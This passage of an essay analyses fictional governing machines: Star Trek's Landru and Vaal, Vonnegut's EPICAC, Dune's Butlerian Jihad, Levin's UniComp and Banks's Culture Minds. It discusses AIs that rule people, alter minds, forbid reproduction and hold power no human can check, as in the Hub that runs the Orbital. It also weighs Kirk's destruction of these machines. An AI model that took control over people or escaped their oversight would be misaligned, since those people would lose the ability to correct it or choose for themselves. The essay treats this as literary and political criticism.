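The one exception to this peace is the Festival, which begins when a bell rings at six in the evening. People riot and assault one another until six the next morning. Reviewers often guess that it releases feelings Landru otherwise suppresses, but nobody in the episode says so. The Festival badly traumatises a young woman named Tula, so Landru's claim to have abolished "the ancient evils" isn't true even on his own planet.

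The original Landru was a leader who ended a terrible war about six thousand years ago and took his people back to a simpler life. He left behind a computer with his knowledge, and it now speaks through his image. Like Unity's founders, he was trying to stop people from destroying themselves, but his solution is still in place several thousand years after the danger passed.

In "The Apple", a stone serpent's head on the planet Gamma Trianguli VI is the entrance to a machine, Vaal. It controls the weather, keeps the villagers healthy and apparently stops them from ageing. They feed it explosive rocks, according to Reflections on Film and Television's *Star Trek 50th Anniversary Blogging* (2016). Vaal forbids love and children because the villagers don't die and so don't need to be replaced. The villagers are friendly and seem content. When Vaal orders them to kill the visitors, they don't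 know what the word "kill" means, so their leader, Akuta, demonstrates on a piece of fruit.

### How Kirk defeats them

Kirk ends Landru's rule by arguing with the computer. Landru says it exists for the good of the Body and keeps creativity to itself. Spock, the *Enterprise*'s half-alien science officer, replies that the Body needs creativity to be healthy. If so, Landru has been harming what it was built to protect. Kirk tells Landru that it is the evil it must destroy, and the computer destroys itself.

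Keith DeCandido, in Reactor's *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* (2015), calls the argument specious, and it does depend on two meanings of "life". The Body has survived for thousands of years, so it doesn't need creativity to live in the ordinary sense. It may need creativity to live well, but Landru could have denied that or asked for evidence. The scene is more interesting as a contrast with Colossus. Landru's builders never protected its purpose against reinterpretation, so a stranger can correct it by talking to it. But a villain could just as easily persuade a computer that accepts any plausible argument from any visitor.

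Vaal weakens between feedings, and it is also using power to drag the *Enterprise* out of orbit. Memory Alpha's *The Apple (episode)* describes how Kirk has his crew keep the villagers from feeding it while the ship fires on it. Vaal exhausts itself trying to resist and goes dead. Forbin had hoped to exploit the same dependence on people in Colossus, but Kirk has a starship, and there are no cities for Vaal to threaten.

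### Does a society have to grow?

When Spock reminds Kirk of the Prime Directive on Beta III, Kirk answers that it "refers to a living, growing culture". Spock does not admire Landru's world, which he has described as having "the peace of the factory, the tranquility of the machine". But Kirk's exception could make the rule useless, because a rule against interference exists mainly to restrain visitors who are sure that their own way of life is better, and such visitors will often conclude that the locals have stopped growing. Many human communities have kept the same customs for centuries without wanting outsiders to rescue them.

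Beta III may still be changing, since someone there has presumably been designing new clothes. A reader commenting on DeCandido's review points out that the landing party's first disguises fail because they are based on century-old reports and the local clothes have changed since then.

McCoy makes a stronger claim in "The Apple". He says he can find no progress in ten thousand years and concludes, "This isn't life. It's stagnation" (quoted in the m0vie blog, 2014). He believes people have an absolute right to "a free and unchained environment" in which they can grow. If he is correct, Vaal has been violating the villagers' rights, whether or not they have noticed.

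Spock objects that McCoy is applying human standards to people who aren't human. He says they are healthy and happy and have a right to choose a system that works for them. He calls the exchange of food for care "a splendid example of reciprocity". Martin Puddephatt, in *Adam, Spock, and Eve*, sides with Spock, arguing that the visitors have been there for less than a day and judge everything by what they know from home. The m0vie blog accuses Kirk and McCoy of imposing their own view of the world on the villagers, just as Vaal does.

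These critics are right about Kirk's haste, but Spock's appeal to choice assumes that the villagers agreed to serve Vaal. Eugene Myers, in Reactor's *The Apple*, asks how Spock knows this, since nobody can say what happened in the "dim time" when their service began. Puddephatt thinks they choose to obey, because they have what they need and aren't threatened with violence. But when two of them copy the visitors and kiss, Vaal shakes the ground and Akuta scolds them. The villagers have had little opportunity to choose, since they have never heard of another way to live and their ruler reacts like this to a kiss.

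Kirk could have used this to make a better case. The Prime Directive lets societies decide their own future. When a machine prevents people from deciding anything, leaving them alone protects the machine's decision rather than theirs. Kirk wouldn't need to measure growth to make this argument, and he could still leave a peaceful, unchanging village alone if its people were free to change it. The argument applies most clearly to Landru, who alters minds by force, and less clearly to Vaal, because nobody knows how the villagers would live if Vaal merely stopped forbidding things.

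A simpler justification is self-defence. Both computers are pulling the *Enterprise* down, and more than four hundred people will die if Kirk does nothing. Myers suspects that Kirk cares more about saving the ship than about the villagers' welfare. That would be a good reason to stop the attack, but it doesn't settle whether Vaal should stay off once the ship is safe. The scriptwriters have each computer threaten the ship, so Kirk doesn't have to decide whether he would free its people if the ship were in no danger.

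### What the freed people wanted

Beta III has an underground resistance. Reger hides the landing party, and Marplon, who operates the mind-altering chamber, secretly spares Kirk and Spock. Both men want to be rid of Landru, so Kirk isn't acting entirely on his own judgement. But when Kirk asks Reger to take him to Landru, Reger panics and begs the Lawgivers to make him part of the Body again. Most of the others can't give a meaningful opinion while Landru controls their minds, since even McCoy becomes loyal to Landru after entering the chamber.

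The villagers under Vaal don't resist. A few are curious about kissing, but that doesn't mean they want to grow old. After Vaal is destroyed, Akuta protests that it put the fruit on the trees and made the rain fall, and that "Vaal cared for us." Kirk promises the villagers that they will learn to build, think and work for themselves. He calls this freedom and says, "You'll like it, a lot." He may be right, but like Colossus with Forbin, he is telling them what they will want.

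Kirk could hardly have held a vote beforehand. If he had been able to switch the computers off without destroying them, people might have tried living without Landru or Vaal and then voted. But Landru blows up and Spock pronounces Vaal dead. Colossus's builders made their decision irreversible to guard against human weakness, and Kirk's decisions are also irreversible, although he makes them in the name of choice.

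### After the *Enterprise* leaves

Lindstrom, a sociologist, stays on Beta III with a team to help. He happily reports half a dozen domestic quarrels and two real fights in one morning, and says life there may not be paradise but is "certainly human". Neither he nor Kirk mentions Tula. DeCandido wonders who now runs the food supply and the sewers. People who have never made their own decisions will need to organise a planet, and some of them will remember what they did at the Festival.

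The villagers on Gamma Trianguli VI may be in more danger. Without Vaal they will presumably begin to age, and they have never raised a child or survived a bad harvest. The Federation promises to teach them, but Myers expects them to become as dependent on it as they were on Vaal. They would have a kinder guardian but still no control. McCoy is satisfied that the crew has put them back on "a normal course of social evolution", while Spock compares their fate to the expulsion from Eden. The episode ends with Kirk turning this comparison into a joke about Spock's pointed ears.

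Later stories show what happened to these societies after the episodes ended. According to Reflections on Film and Television, a comic-book sequel to "The Apple" shows the freed villagers splitting into factions and murdering one another until Spock proposes restoring Vaal. In the animated comedy *Star Trek: Lower Decks*, according to TV Tropes, another Starfleet captain visits Beta III about a century after Kirk and finds the people worshipping Landru again.

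### Insiders and strangers

Barris and Forbin know the computers they are fighting and will have to live with the results. They have good reason to consider what will happen if they fail, because their friends and colleagues share the risk. But as insiders, they are also within the computers' reach. Colossus can watch Forbin in his home and punish his country for what he does, and Barris wins only because Vulcan 3 hasn't yet gained that much power. People become less able to resist a computer like Colossus the longer it rules.

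An outsider like Kirk doesn't have this problem, because he depends on neither Landru nor Vaal and grew up with other ways of living to compare theirs with. But he knows very little about the people he frees, and he won't be there if the crops fail. Clarke's Alvin, a native who has travelled, has some of a native's knowledge and some of an outsider's perspective. Banks's Culture regularly intervenes in other societies, but it at least tries to predict the consequences first.

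The resistance on Beta III could have been the basis for a better rescue. Reger and Marplon know the planet, have their own reasons to oppose Landru and will still be there the following year. Kirk uses them mainly to find the computer. Once it is gone, he tells Marplon, who is now on his own, that he hopes Marplon is up to it.

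## People who rule through machines: Player Piano, Dune and This Perfect Day

Three American novels take up Wiener's fear of the people who own a governing machine. In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), managers and engineers run the United States with the help of a planning computer. Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) is set thousands of years after a revolt against computers and the people who used them to enslave others. In Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day* (1970), a man rules the world, though nearly everybody believes a computer does.

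### EPICAC plans the economy

In Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, the managers, engineers and civil servants of Ilium, New York, live in the northwest of the town, the machines are in the northeast, and almost everyone else lives across the river in Homestead. Vonnegut remarks that dynamiting the bridge between the two sides would disturb few people's daily routines. During a recent world war, the managers learned to run the factories without the workers who had gone to fight. After the workers came home there were riots, and the government jailed thousands of people under antisabotage laws.

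In *Player Piano*, a computer called EPICAC XIV, installed in Carlsbad Caverns, determines how many refrigerators, door knobs and packs of cards the country can have and what they will cost. It also determines how many engineers and soldiers the country needs, and which test scores separate useful people from useless ones. Factories follow its production schedule. When Paul Proteus, the manager of the Ilium Works, checks a group of welding machines, he finds that they will run for three more days and then stop until headquarters sends another order. His deputy will then set them to make as many refrigerator backs as EPICAC has calculated the economy can absorb.

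A planner needs to know what people will buy. Lange expected consumers to go on choosing for themselves, so that economists could check a computer's forecasts against real purchases. In *Player Piano* that check has largely gone. Edgar Hagstrohm, whom the personnel machines select as a statistically average American, has a house, car and furniture that came as a package. Payroll machines pay for them out of his wages and replace them with newer models, leaving him thirty dollars to spend as he likes. Ewing Halyard, a State Department official, praises the "orderly, predictable consumer habits" this produces, and recalls a crazy neighbour from the old days who spent all his money on an electric organ. The forecasts are accurate partly because machines do the buying, so EPICAC's figures would not show whether Hagstrohm would rather have an organ than a new refrigerator.

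Halyard insists that none of this is communism. Private owners keep the factories, a committee of industrial leaders co-ordinates them, and the government taxes the machines to pay the people they have displaced. Citizens can still vote, but the President they elected, Jonathan Lynn, came straight from a television show and reads out speeches that other people write. Halyard reflects that politics now has almost nothing to do with government.

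### What the displaced workers lack

In a Homestead saloon, a man tells Proteus that his son has just failed the national classification tests, in which six hundred young people competed for 27 college places. The boy can take apart any machine and put it back together, but the Works accepts only people with graduate degrees. He must choose between the Army and the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps. Members of the Corps call themselves the "Reeks and Wrecks" and stand about in crews of forty while one man fills a pothole. Proteus suggests a repair shop, but the father answers that every clever machinist in town had the same idea when he lost his job.

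One of those machinists, Rudy Hertz, is in the saloon too. Years earlier, Proteus and two other young engineers recorded the movements of Hertz's lathe on a loop of tape, and the tape can now run a thousand lathes the way he once ran one. Hertz bears no grudge, and he puts a nickel in the player piano in Proteus's honour. He says you can almost see a ghost sitting at the moving keys.

Proteus's wife, Anita, isn't impressed by his guilt. She points out that the boy has food, clothes and a home, which is what he would have if he were "running a stupid machine" and swearing at it. Proteus raises a similar objection with James Lasher, a minister who turns out to be organising a rebellion, asking why people complained about their jobs if they were so fond of them. Lasher concedes that factory work had stopped satisfying people long before the machines took it over, since half the workers didn't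 understand what they were making. But they had also learned for generations to judge themselves by their economic usefulness, which they suddenly lost when the machines replaced them.

If that is the trouble, people might learn to judge themselves by something else. Proteus wishes it were a hundred years later, with everybody used to the change. But the managers make this harder because they still rank everyone by usefulness and put each person's IQ on public record. Most people therefore learn at about eighteen that they will be judged by their usefulness and that they won't be useful.

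The Shah of Bratpuhr, a religious leader whom Halyard is showing round the country, sees this more clearly than his hosts. In his language, people are either the elite or *Takaru*, slaves. When Halyard tells him that the road crews are citizens, he takes "citizen" to be the English word for *Takaru*. At the Hagstrohms' house, he learns that the washing machine cleans clothes in seconds, and he asks what Wanda Hagstrohm is in such a hurry to get to. "Live!" says the manager of the housing development. Wanda, blushing, says she watches television. The machine has been broken for a month, and she doesn't mind washing clothes in a tub because it gives her something to do.

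Vonnegut makes this a little too easy, since plenty of women who had to use a washtub in 1952 would have been glad to stop. Wanda's complaint to her husband that evening is more convincing. She says her mother and grandmother also grew fat, but somebody needed them, whereas even her six-year-old daughter could run this house. Hagstrohm, who has been having an affair, tells her that bad pleasures are the only ones left to a man who is no good to anybody. More free time or a bigger allowance wouldn't help either of them much.

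The Shah also kneels before EPICAC and recites an ancient riddle that only a god can answer. When it just hums, he pronounces it a false god. Halyard later offers to send American engineers to modernise Bratpuhr, and the Shah asks him to find out first from EPICAC "what people are for". A planning computer can't answer that question, which repeats the managers' mistake of assuming that people must be for something, as refrigerators are. Proteus comes closer to an answer at his trial, where he says that humanity's main business is to do a good job of being human.

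### Why the rebels repair the machines

Lasher's movement calls itself the Ghost Shirt Society, after the Native Americans who in 1890 hoped that sacred shirts would stop the US Cavalry's bullets. Its moderate open letter grants that machines won the war and that replacing workers isn't always bad, but calls it lawless to replace workers without regard for what people want. It proposes that people go back to controlling machines, and that the country consider how each new machine would change people's lives before deciding whether to introduce it. This would give people oversight of technology in general, which they have never had in Ilium.

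The letter bears Proteus's signature, but a professor wrote it and mailed it while Proteus was asleep. The Society has drugged him and made him its leader because of his famous father. When Proteus tries to leave, his oldest friend, Ed Finnerty, confirms that he would kill him if ordered to. Proteus is the rebels' figurehead and, like President Lynn, has little say in his own speeches.

They plan to seize about a dozen places in Ilium with little damage and then put people in charge of the automatic equipment. Instead, the crowds blow up the sewage plant, burn the museum and set off to wreck the bakery, although Proteus tells them they will need the bread. Only two other cities fall, and the men assigned to destroy EPICAC fail because they try to put nitroglycerine in Coke bottles. From a helicopter, the army tells the town to surrender its leaders or face a six-month blockade. The leaders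 decide to use the blockade to show how happily people can live with almost no machines.

They soon come across a cheering crowd at the ruined railway station. Bud Calhoun, an inventor who belongs to the Society, and an out-of-work mechanic have repaired a vending machine that sells Orange-O, a drink almost nobody in the country could stomach. People line up for it. Then the two men start on the ticket machine, while a boy hunts through the rubble for a motor to build a gadget that plays the drums.

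The crowd repairing the machines may never have objected to machines as such. The mechanic was desperately unhappy when Proteus met him before the revolt. He is smiling now because he is doing what he does best, which, as Vonnegut observes, is replacing men like himself with machines. He hated having no part in the machinery, and the repairs give him one for a morning. This is half of what the letter asked for. The other half is to ask what a town full of repaired machines would do to its mechanics, and nobody at the station does. Butler's machines gained ground because they were useful, and people also enjoy repairing these.

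The engineers in *Player Piano* got into the same trouble by enjoying their work. Sitting among the wreckage, Proteus and Finnerty remember how exciting it was to record Hertz's movements on tape and get the lathe to run from it. Finnerty says he was never happier, and was so absorbed that he never looked up. The novel has careerists too, but its ruling class did most of the damage by keeping the interesting work for itself.

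### What *Dune* says about the Butlerian Jihad

Readers of *Dune* learn about its revolt mainly from one conversation. A senior member of the Bene Gesserit, a secretive order of women, is testing Paul Atreides, the fifteen-year-old heir to a dukedom. She tells him that people once turned their thinking over to machines, hoping to become free. But this only "permitted other men with machines to enslave them", she says, in a line quoted by Indulgexpress, an Indian lifestyle site. Atreides recites the commandment that came out of the revolt, which forbids making a machine in the likeness of the human mind.

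Dune gives few details about the Butlerian Jihad, or Great Revolt. Its glossary describes the revolt as a crusade against computers, thinking machines and conscious robots. It lasted nearly a century and ended about ten thousand years before the story begins. Herbert doesn't describe a computer giving orders or an army of robots, and the only slave-owners he mentions are human.

He seems to have thought about real computers in much the same way. O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert* quotes a 1968 article Herbert wrote for the *San Francisco Examiner*, in which he imagined historians of 2068 looking back on a bloody revolt against computer control. In the article, somebody has used computer data that grew out of a national data centre to persecute people who disagreed with the majority. The article fits this reading of *Dune*, but he wrote it three years after the novel, so it can't prove what he meant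 there.

Many people now know a different version from *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), a prequel by Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson, in which free humans fight thinking machines that have conquered most of humanity. The two versions are easily confused. Indulgexpress quotes Herbert's line about "other men" and then describes the revolt as a rebellion against machines that had taken over. Herbert's mention of conscious robots is consistent with such a war, but nothing in *Dune* requires it.

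The difference changes the lesson of the Jihad. Destroying the machines would have ended the tyranny if the machines themselves had seized power. But if people had used them to enslave others, destroying them removed one means of control, and anyone who still wanted to rule could look for another.

### Did the ban make people free?

Several groups of highly trained people do the work that computers once did. Mentats memorise huge amounts of data and calculate probabilities for the rulers who employ them. The navigators of the Spacing Guild combine advanced mathematics with melange, a drug that lets them see a little way into the future and so find a safe course between the stars. The Bene Gesserit train to control their own nerves and to notice the slightest tension in someone's shoulders. They can also command people through the Voice, a way of speaking that exploits the listener's weaknesses.

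The ban on thinking machines succeeded in one respect. The old woman tells Atreides that it forced human minds to develop. O'Reilly sees the Jihad as the start of a science of inner experience, whose students trust their trained senses where people today would trust a thermometer. The opposite happens in "The Machine Stops", where people's minds and bodies decline.

But only a few people acquire these talents, and they don't share the power that comes with them. The Guild has a monopoly on travel between the stars. The Bene Gesserit have spent generations secretly arranging marriages and births to breed a superior human being. O'Reilly describes the Empire as static and rigidly divided by class, with rules even for assassination. The Guild's navigators govern by forecast without a computer, always choosing the safest course they can foresee. Atreides reflects that this course leads down into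 stagnation.

The ban does make it harder to gain power by copying people's skills. Once Proteus had recorded Rudy Hertz's movements on tape, he could run a thousand lathes without asking Hertz again. A duke who wants a thousand Mentats has to find and train a thousand people, any of whom may grow old, refuse an order or change sides. But skills that take years to teach are expensive, so only great families and wealthy orders can afford much of them. Cheap computers might have given everyone else some of the same abilities. Under the ban, a merchant who built a computer to compete with the Guild's navigators would be committing sacrilege, so a law meant to prevent slavery also protects the Guild's monopoly.

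Atreides defeats the Guild by threatening to destroy the source of melange, which exists only on the desert planet Arrakis. He becomes emperor and controls the drug himself instead of opening space travel to everyone. His followers regard him as a messiah and have turned their thinking over to him in the hope that this will set them free, and they go on to wage a holy war in his name.

### UniComp and the Family

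The rulers in *This Perfect Day*, unlike those in *Dune*, rule in secret. The novel's page on Levin's official website describes a world run by a single supercomputer, UniComp, buried beneath the Swiss Alps. "Uni" assigns each person a profession and a continent to live on, and decides whom they marry and whether they may have children. Everyone wears a permanent bracelet and holds it to scanners, which show where they may go and what they may do. People call themselves the Family, share eight first names, and eat "totalcakes". War, hunger and crime have disappeared, and it rains only at night.

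Uni also reduces people's desire to get past the scanners, which would otherwise be a weak form of control. Every month each member receives a treatment, a mixture of drugs that keeps them satisfied and co-operative. A counsellor watches for signs that someone needs a stronger dose, and members report their own and other people's offences at weekly meetings. Members receive a fatal overdose at about 62, and everyone thinks these deaths are natural because some people die at 61 and others at 63.

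The hero's grandfather nicknames him Chip and teaches him to play at wanting things, such as a job he might pick for himself. His adviser tells him that picking is selfish. When Chip later considers evading his treatments, he is appalled at himself. In a passage that Mises Wire quotes in its review, he scoffs at the idea that consent has anything to do with a treatment that preserves his health and the whole Family's. Uni has given him food, clothes and an education, and even permitted his conception.

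He is right that he owes Uni everything he has, but only because Uni lets nobody get anything from anyone else. The treatments also partly shape his opinion of them. He can judge them fairly only after missing some, so the programme can't allow people to stop and see how they feel. When an earthquake eventually delays one of his doses, he begins to remember what he used to want.

### The islands and the recruits

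Chip and a woman named Lilac notice that old museum maps show islands missing from modern ones. They guess that people who couldn't be treated, the "incurables", have escaped there. Chip finds a boat on a beach and they reach Majorca, where they learn that Uni deliberately guides incurables towards the islands and keeps them there. Uni had apparently left the boat for them to find.

In *This Perfect Day*, letting rebels escape to islands takes less effort than hunting them down. A few people will always resist the drugs, and if they stayed, they might teach others to resist. On an island they can live freely without affecting anyone in the Family. Because they get there by their own efforts, they are likely to think they have won.

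Some islanders are not satisfied with that, and Chip gathers a group to blow up UniComp's refrigeration system. They get as far as the computer before one of them draws a gun and reveals that he works for its "programmers", who live in a luxurious city underneath it. The programmers have let the attack come this far as a test, and they invite anyone resourceful enough to reach UniComp to join them. Their leader is Wei, one of the founders of this world, whom the Family believes to be long dead. He has stayed alive by having surgeons transplant his head onto a series of young bodies.

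Ruling classes have often promoted talented opponents, and Wei makes rebellion the test for joining his. He removes the rebels' best leaders, gains their abilities, and gives them comforts they would lose in a revolution. They can tell themselves that they will do some good from inside. The people they left behind know only that another group set out and never came back.

The method is flawed because it brings the system's most capable enemies to live next to the computer. They must stay clear-headed to be useful, so luxury has to keep them compliant, as drugs do for the Family. Chip spends nine months pretending it has worked, and even lets surgeons replace his one green eye with a brown one to match everybody else's. When the next group of attackers arrives, he takes their explosives.

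### Who sets the machine's aims?

In This Perfect Day, UniComp's policies would change if Wei changed his mind, because he alone may program the computer. The other programmers only do administrative work. UniComp makes countless decisions about people's lives, but it is the instrument of a human tyranny, and the Family's belief that an impartial machine treats everyone alike is one of Wei's best protections. People who may resent a man for choosing their spouse find it harder to resent a computer, and it wouldn't occur to them to look for anyone behind it.

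In *Player Piano*, no hidden ruler controls EPICAC. Efficiency became the country's aim during the war, when survival depended on production, and the managers kept pursuing it in peacetime without deciding to. They own and run the machines, but this doesn't protect them individually. The State Department's personnel machines detect that Halyard never properly earned his doctorate and automatically begin fraud proceedings against him. His superior promises to help, but Halyard knows it is no use. The managers could give EPICAC a different aim if they all changed their minds at once, but a single manager who has doubts is rebuffed, as Proteus is when his superior, Kroner, tells him to keep to his own side of the river.

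Killing a tyrant would therefore do little for Ilium, but it might have been enough for the Family. Wei dies in a struggle with Chip after admitting, of control, that "there's joy in having it". Chip could then have tried to take over the computer, reduce the treatments gradually and let people decide how much of UniComp to keep. This would have been kinder to people who have never had to find their own food. But it would also have left one man, sure of his own good intentions, in sole control, with the surviving programmers competing to replace him. Chip blows up the computer instead. When an angry programmer confronts him on his way out, he repeats Wei's last words and says that everything else was rationalisation. He then flies home to Majorca through the first daytime rain he has ever seen, over millions of people who don't yet know that their treatments have ended.

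## How the Minds run the Culture

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, AIs called Minds look after about thirty trillion people. They are much more powerful than UniComp, through which one man secretly ruled the world, and no human controls them. The Culture has no money, laws or head of government. The Minds run its ships and habitats and are citizens, as are humans and drones, which are floating robots roughly as intelligent as humans.

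*Artificial intelligences and political organization* (Rumpala, 2012) describes the Culture as a civilisation on anarchist principles whose intelligent machines handle most community affairs. It isn't obvious how a society can be anarchist if machines handle most of its affairs. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994), an essay Ken MacLeod posted to an internet discussion group for Banks, gives the fullest explanation. It opens with a reminder that the Culture doesn't exist. In a 2011 interview, *In conversation with David Conyers*, Banks called the Culture "more of a symbol, not a blueprint", and said humans might have to alter their own genes before they could live in anything like it. But he also gave reasons why such a society might arise.

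### Why states lose control in space

A government can besiege a rebellious town on a planet. A ship or habitat in space is harder to besiege, because it has to be nearly self-sufficient and may be able to move away. The government could destroy it, but would then lose whatever it wanted from it. Banks also thinks killing rebels creates more of them, so a state that kills all of its hundred rebels will have two or three hundred by the end of the day. In his fictional history, ships and habitats from seven or eight humanoid species broke away from governments and companies about nine thousand years ago and formed a loose federation to protect their independence.

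Banks concedes that the state may win at first, but argues that the rebels need to win only once. Suppose a state has a 90% chance of crushing each revolt. Its chance of crushing ten in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, and its chance of crushing 22 is below 10%. This assumes that the state doesn't get better at crushing revolts, and that a rebel victory is permanent. But a free habitat also has to survive every later attempt to conquer it, so its chance of staying free falls with each attempt in the same way.

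Inside a habitat, people depend on one another and on the machinery that keeps them alive. Banks expects this to make them co-operate, while the habitats largely leave one another alone, a result he calls "socialism within, anarchy without". Dependence doesn't guarantee solidarity, since Forster's characters also depend on machinery for their air and end up alone in their rooms. Dependence also gives a great deal of power to whoever runs the machinery, usually a Mind in the Culture, even on a ship that has escaped a distant government.

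### Planning, and what abundance can't supply

Banks also makes an economic argument, that a planned economy could be both more productive and more moral than a market. He compares the market to evolution, which tries everything and keeps what works, and complains that it makes no distinction between leaving some material unused and leaving conscious beings to suffer. Intelligent planners, he argues, can choose a distant goal and work towards it. Banks wants everybody to help choose the kind of objective that Lange's computer had to be given. He says planning requires the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of ordinary citizens in setting the goals and designing the plans, a condition he thinks every real planned economy failed to meet.

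The Culture has less to plan than this suggests, because its machines make enough of everything for goods to be free. Machines too simple to be conscious do the factory work, and Banks says the Culture exploits them no more than we exploit an insect that pollinates a fruit tree. Anyone who enjoys supervising a factory can do so, and the Culture adjusts the amount of supervision to how many people want to do it. Banks noticed the same difficulty as Vonnegut, and says that people hate to feel exploited but also hate to feel useless. Adjustable jobs probably wouldn't stop people from feeling useless, because a supervisor who knows that her job exists because she wanted one may enjoy it without feeling needed.

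Even with free goods, people can still disagree about things that nobody can duplicate, such as a valley that some want a road through and others don't. Much of the Culture's local politics is probably about disputes like this.

### What a Hub does

Most of the Culture's people live on Orbitals. An Orbital is a ring about three million kilometres across that orbits a star and spins once a day, which provides gravity and nights. It can hold tens of billions of people. The Hub at its centre houses an AI, often a Mind, that runs or helps to run the Orbital's transport, factories, maintenance and communications. The Hub also acts as a library and directs arriving ships.

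Norman's doctoral thesis on the series, *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, quotes a passage about a Hub that talks to inhabitants individually through millions of human-shaped bodies called avatars. Minds can also see every part of the Culture's habitats, so they can rescue people almost at once. Norman argues that Minds perform most of the functions of a state, including health care, defence and settling disputes, and that readers overlook this because the services work so smoothly and nobody pays taxes for them. He adds that the same surveillance could serve a repressive government. Culture citizens' thoughts remain private, however, because almost everyone, including the Minds, considers reading another person's mind disgraceful.

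A Mind is to its ship what a brain is to a body. The biggest ships, called General Systems Vehicles, are kilometres long and carry millions of people. Each one stores everything the Culture knows and could rebuild the civilisation by itself. This protects the Culture against disasters, but it also makes the Minds hard to overthrow. Bakst could end Multivac's rule by pulling apart one joint in Denver, whereas a Culture citizen who wanted to end the Minds' rule would have no single machine to attack.

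### Manners and slap-drones

Banks says the Culture has manners instead of laws. If people behave badly, nobody talks to them or invites them to parties, and sarcastic anonymous articles about them appear on the information network. Theft is rare because anyone can have a copy of almost anything. If parents mistreat a child, people close to the family can take over supervising the child's upbringing, usually with a Mind's help and after a small vote.

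Murder is the worst offence. The Culture offers the murderer treatment and assigns him a slap-drone, which follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again but otherwise lets him live as he likes. Other violent people get milder versions of this. Williamson's humanoids also follow people around to prevent harm, but they follow everyone, not just those who have already shown they are dangerous, and they forbid anything risky.

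Gossip and snubs can be unfair, since a crowd may punish someone for being odd or for being right too early. An unpopular person on an Orbital can look for better company among billions of people. A slap-drone is harder to escape, and Banks doesn't describe a trial where someone could dispute the need for one. With so much surveillance, there may seldom be any doubt about who killed whom, but it could still be unclear whether a man who has lost his temper twice is violent enough to need a drone. A society without laws has no written standard for deciding.

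### Votes, and who carries them out

Anyone in the Culture may propose a referendum on any subject at any time. Every citizen, human or machine, has one vote, but when an issue affects only part of a habitat, only those who can reasonably claim to be affected may vote. People argue their case on the information network, where, according to Banks, an individual can have the most influence. A Hub or another supervisory machine usually carries out the decision and monitors the results. Humans take part mainly as liaison officers, usually in rotation.

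The Culture has few rules, but it is strict that people's access to power should be "in inverse proportion to their desire for it". A rota helps by giving everyone a turn, including people who would never have applied. People who want to rule get elaborate games to play instead, many of them in virtual reality. The rule would keep out many bullies, but it might also keep out reformers, who often want power because they have noticed something wrong. Ambitious people could also learn to act reluctant.

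The Culture's strictest rule, that the more someone wants power the less they should have, is most awkward for the Minds. A Hub has one vote among billions, but it also runs the network on which people debate, operates the factories, and checks that it has carried out the voters' wishes. No human official has comparable power. Either the Hub wants this power less than anyone else on the Orbital, or the Culture applies the rule only to people. If a Hub ignored a vote, the inhabitants would have no army to send against it and would have to rely on its character and on what other Minds thought of it.

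### The cable cars on Masaq' Orbital

Banks describes one dispute in some detail in *Look to Windward* (2000), and Norman follows it from beginning to end. A citizen named Bregan Latrey asks the Hub to build a system of cable cars across a wild area of Masaq' Orbital. The Hub declines because the area was designed as a wilderness, but it tells him to do it himself and gives him the factory capacity and design time he needs.

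Latrey finds volunteers and starts putting up pylons. Other citizens form a group called the Preservationeers and start undoing his work. The Hub steps in to arbitrate only at this point, and a long series of votes begins, including votes on who may vote. At first only people in the area can take part, but eventually anyone on the Orbital can. In the end Latrey gets permission to finish his pylons, which run for miles, on condition that he doesn't build any elsewhere. The Hub's avatar remarks that "democracy in action can be an unpretty sight".

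Who gets to vote can easily decide such a dispute. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 people living near the pylons object to a cable car, while 60% of the 99,000 people living farther away want one. A local vote rejects the project by 70% to 30%, but a vote of all 100,000 approves it by almost 60% to 40%. Voting on who should vote doesn't fully solve this, because somebody has to decide who takes part in that vote too. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and neither the Culture nor real democracies have solved it, though the Culture has time to keep voting until most people are tired of the subject.

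The people of Masaq' decide this matter. The Hub preferred a wilderness, but the pylons are there anyway. If the people changed their minds, the policy would change, and by that test the Hub doesn't govern the cable cars. Still, Latrey could begin only because the Hub lent him a factory, and it could presumably have stopped him at the start by telling him that its factories were busy.

### Asking a ship for a detour

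If Latrey were a passenger on a starship and wanted to see a supernova, he could suggest the trip to the ship and perhaps persuade other passengers to do the same. Banks says votes on ships are limited, though "even the most arrogant craft at least pretend to listen" when guests ask for a detour or a bigger park. The Mind might agree out of kindness or curiosity, but nothing in the essay suggests that its passengers could make it go if it refused.

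The difference follows from the idea that the ship is the Mind's body, so a vote on the ship's course would be a vote on where the Mind should take its own body. Banks told Roberts (2014) that his ships were not there to be commanded as in *Star Trek*, and he told Conyers that a human captain giving orders to a ship's AI would be as comical as a flea bossing a human about. In his essay, Banks writes that humans and drones aren't needed to run a starship and that their status aboard is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

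The words "passenger", "pet" and "parasite" describe different relationships. Passengers choose a ship and can get off. Pets depend on an owner who is fond of them, and parasites take what they need from a host that would be no worse off without them. A tourist spending a month on a cruise ship is mostly a passenger, but someone born on a General Systems Vehicle, whose family and friends all live there, would have to leave home to get off. Millions of people can live on such a ship, as many as in a small country, without a binding vote on where it goes.

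### Leaving the Culture

People who dislike the Culture may leave it, but they lose access to its technology. Contact, the section that deals with other civilisations, supervises them so that they don't arrive in a simpler society with too great an advantage, and it may interfere if it sees fit. These restrictions are reasonable for an emigrant who hopes to become a god on a backward planet, but they are harsh for anyone else, who will probably age faster and die sooner after leaving.

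Whole communities can leave the Culture. Just before its war with the Idirans, the ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority declared themselves neutral and split off as the Peace faction. Many never fully came back, because the majority wouldn't renounce the use of force. Banks writes that the faction still includes millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals. In most countries, citizens who lose a vote on going to war have to help pay for it, whereas the Culture's pacifists could leave and take their homes with them. A pacifist on an Orbital that voted for war would presumably have had to move.

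### Why the Minds keep people

Butler thought machines would treat people well because they would need people to feed and repair them. The Minds don't need people for either. They design and build other machines themselves, and in their spare time they invent universes with different physical laws, a pastime they call Infinite Fun.

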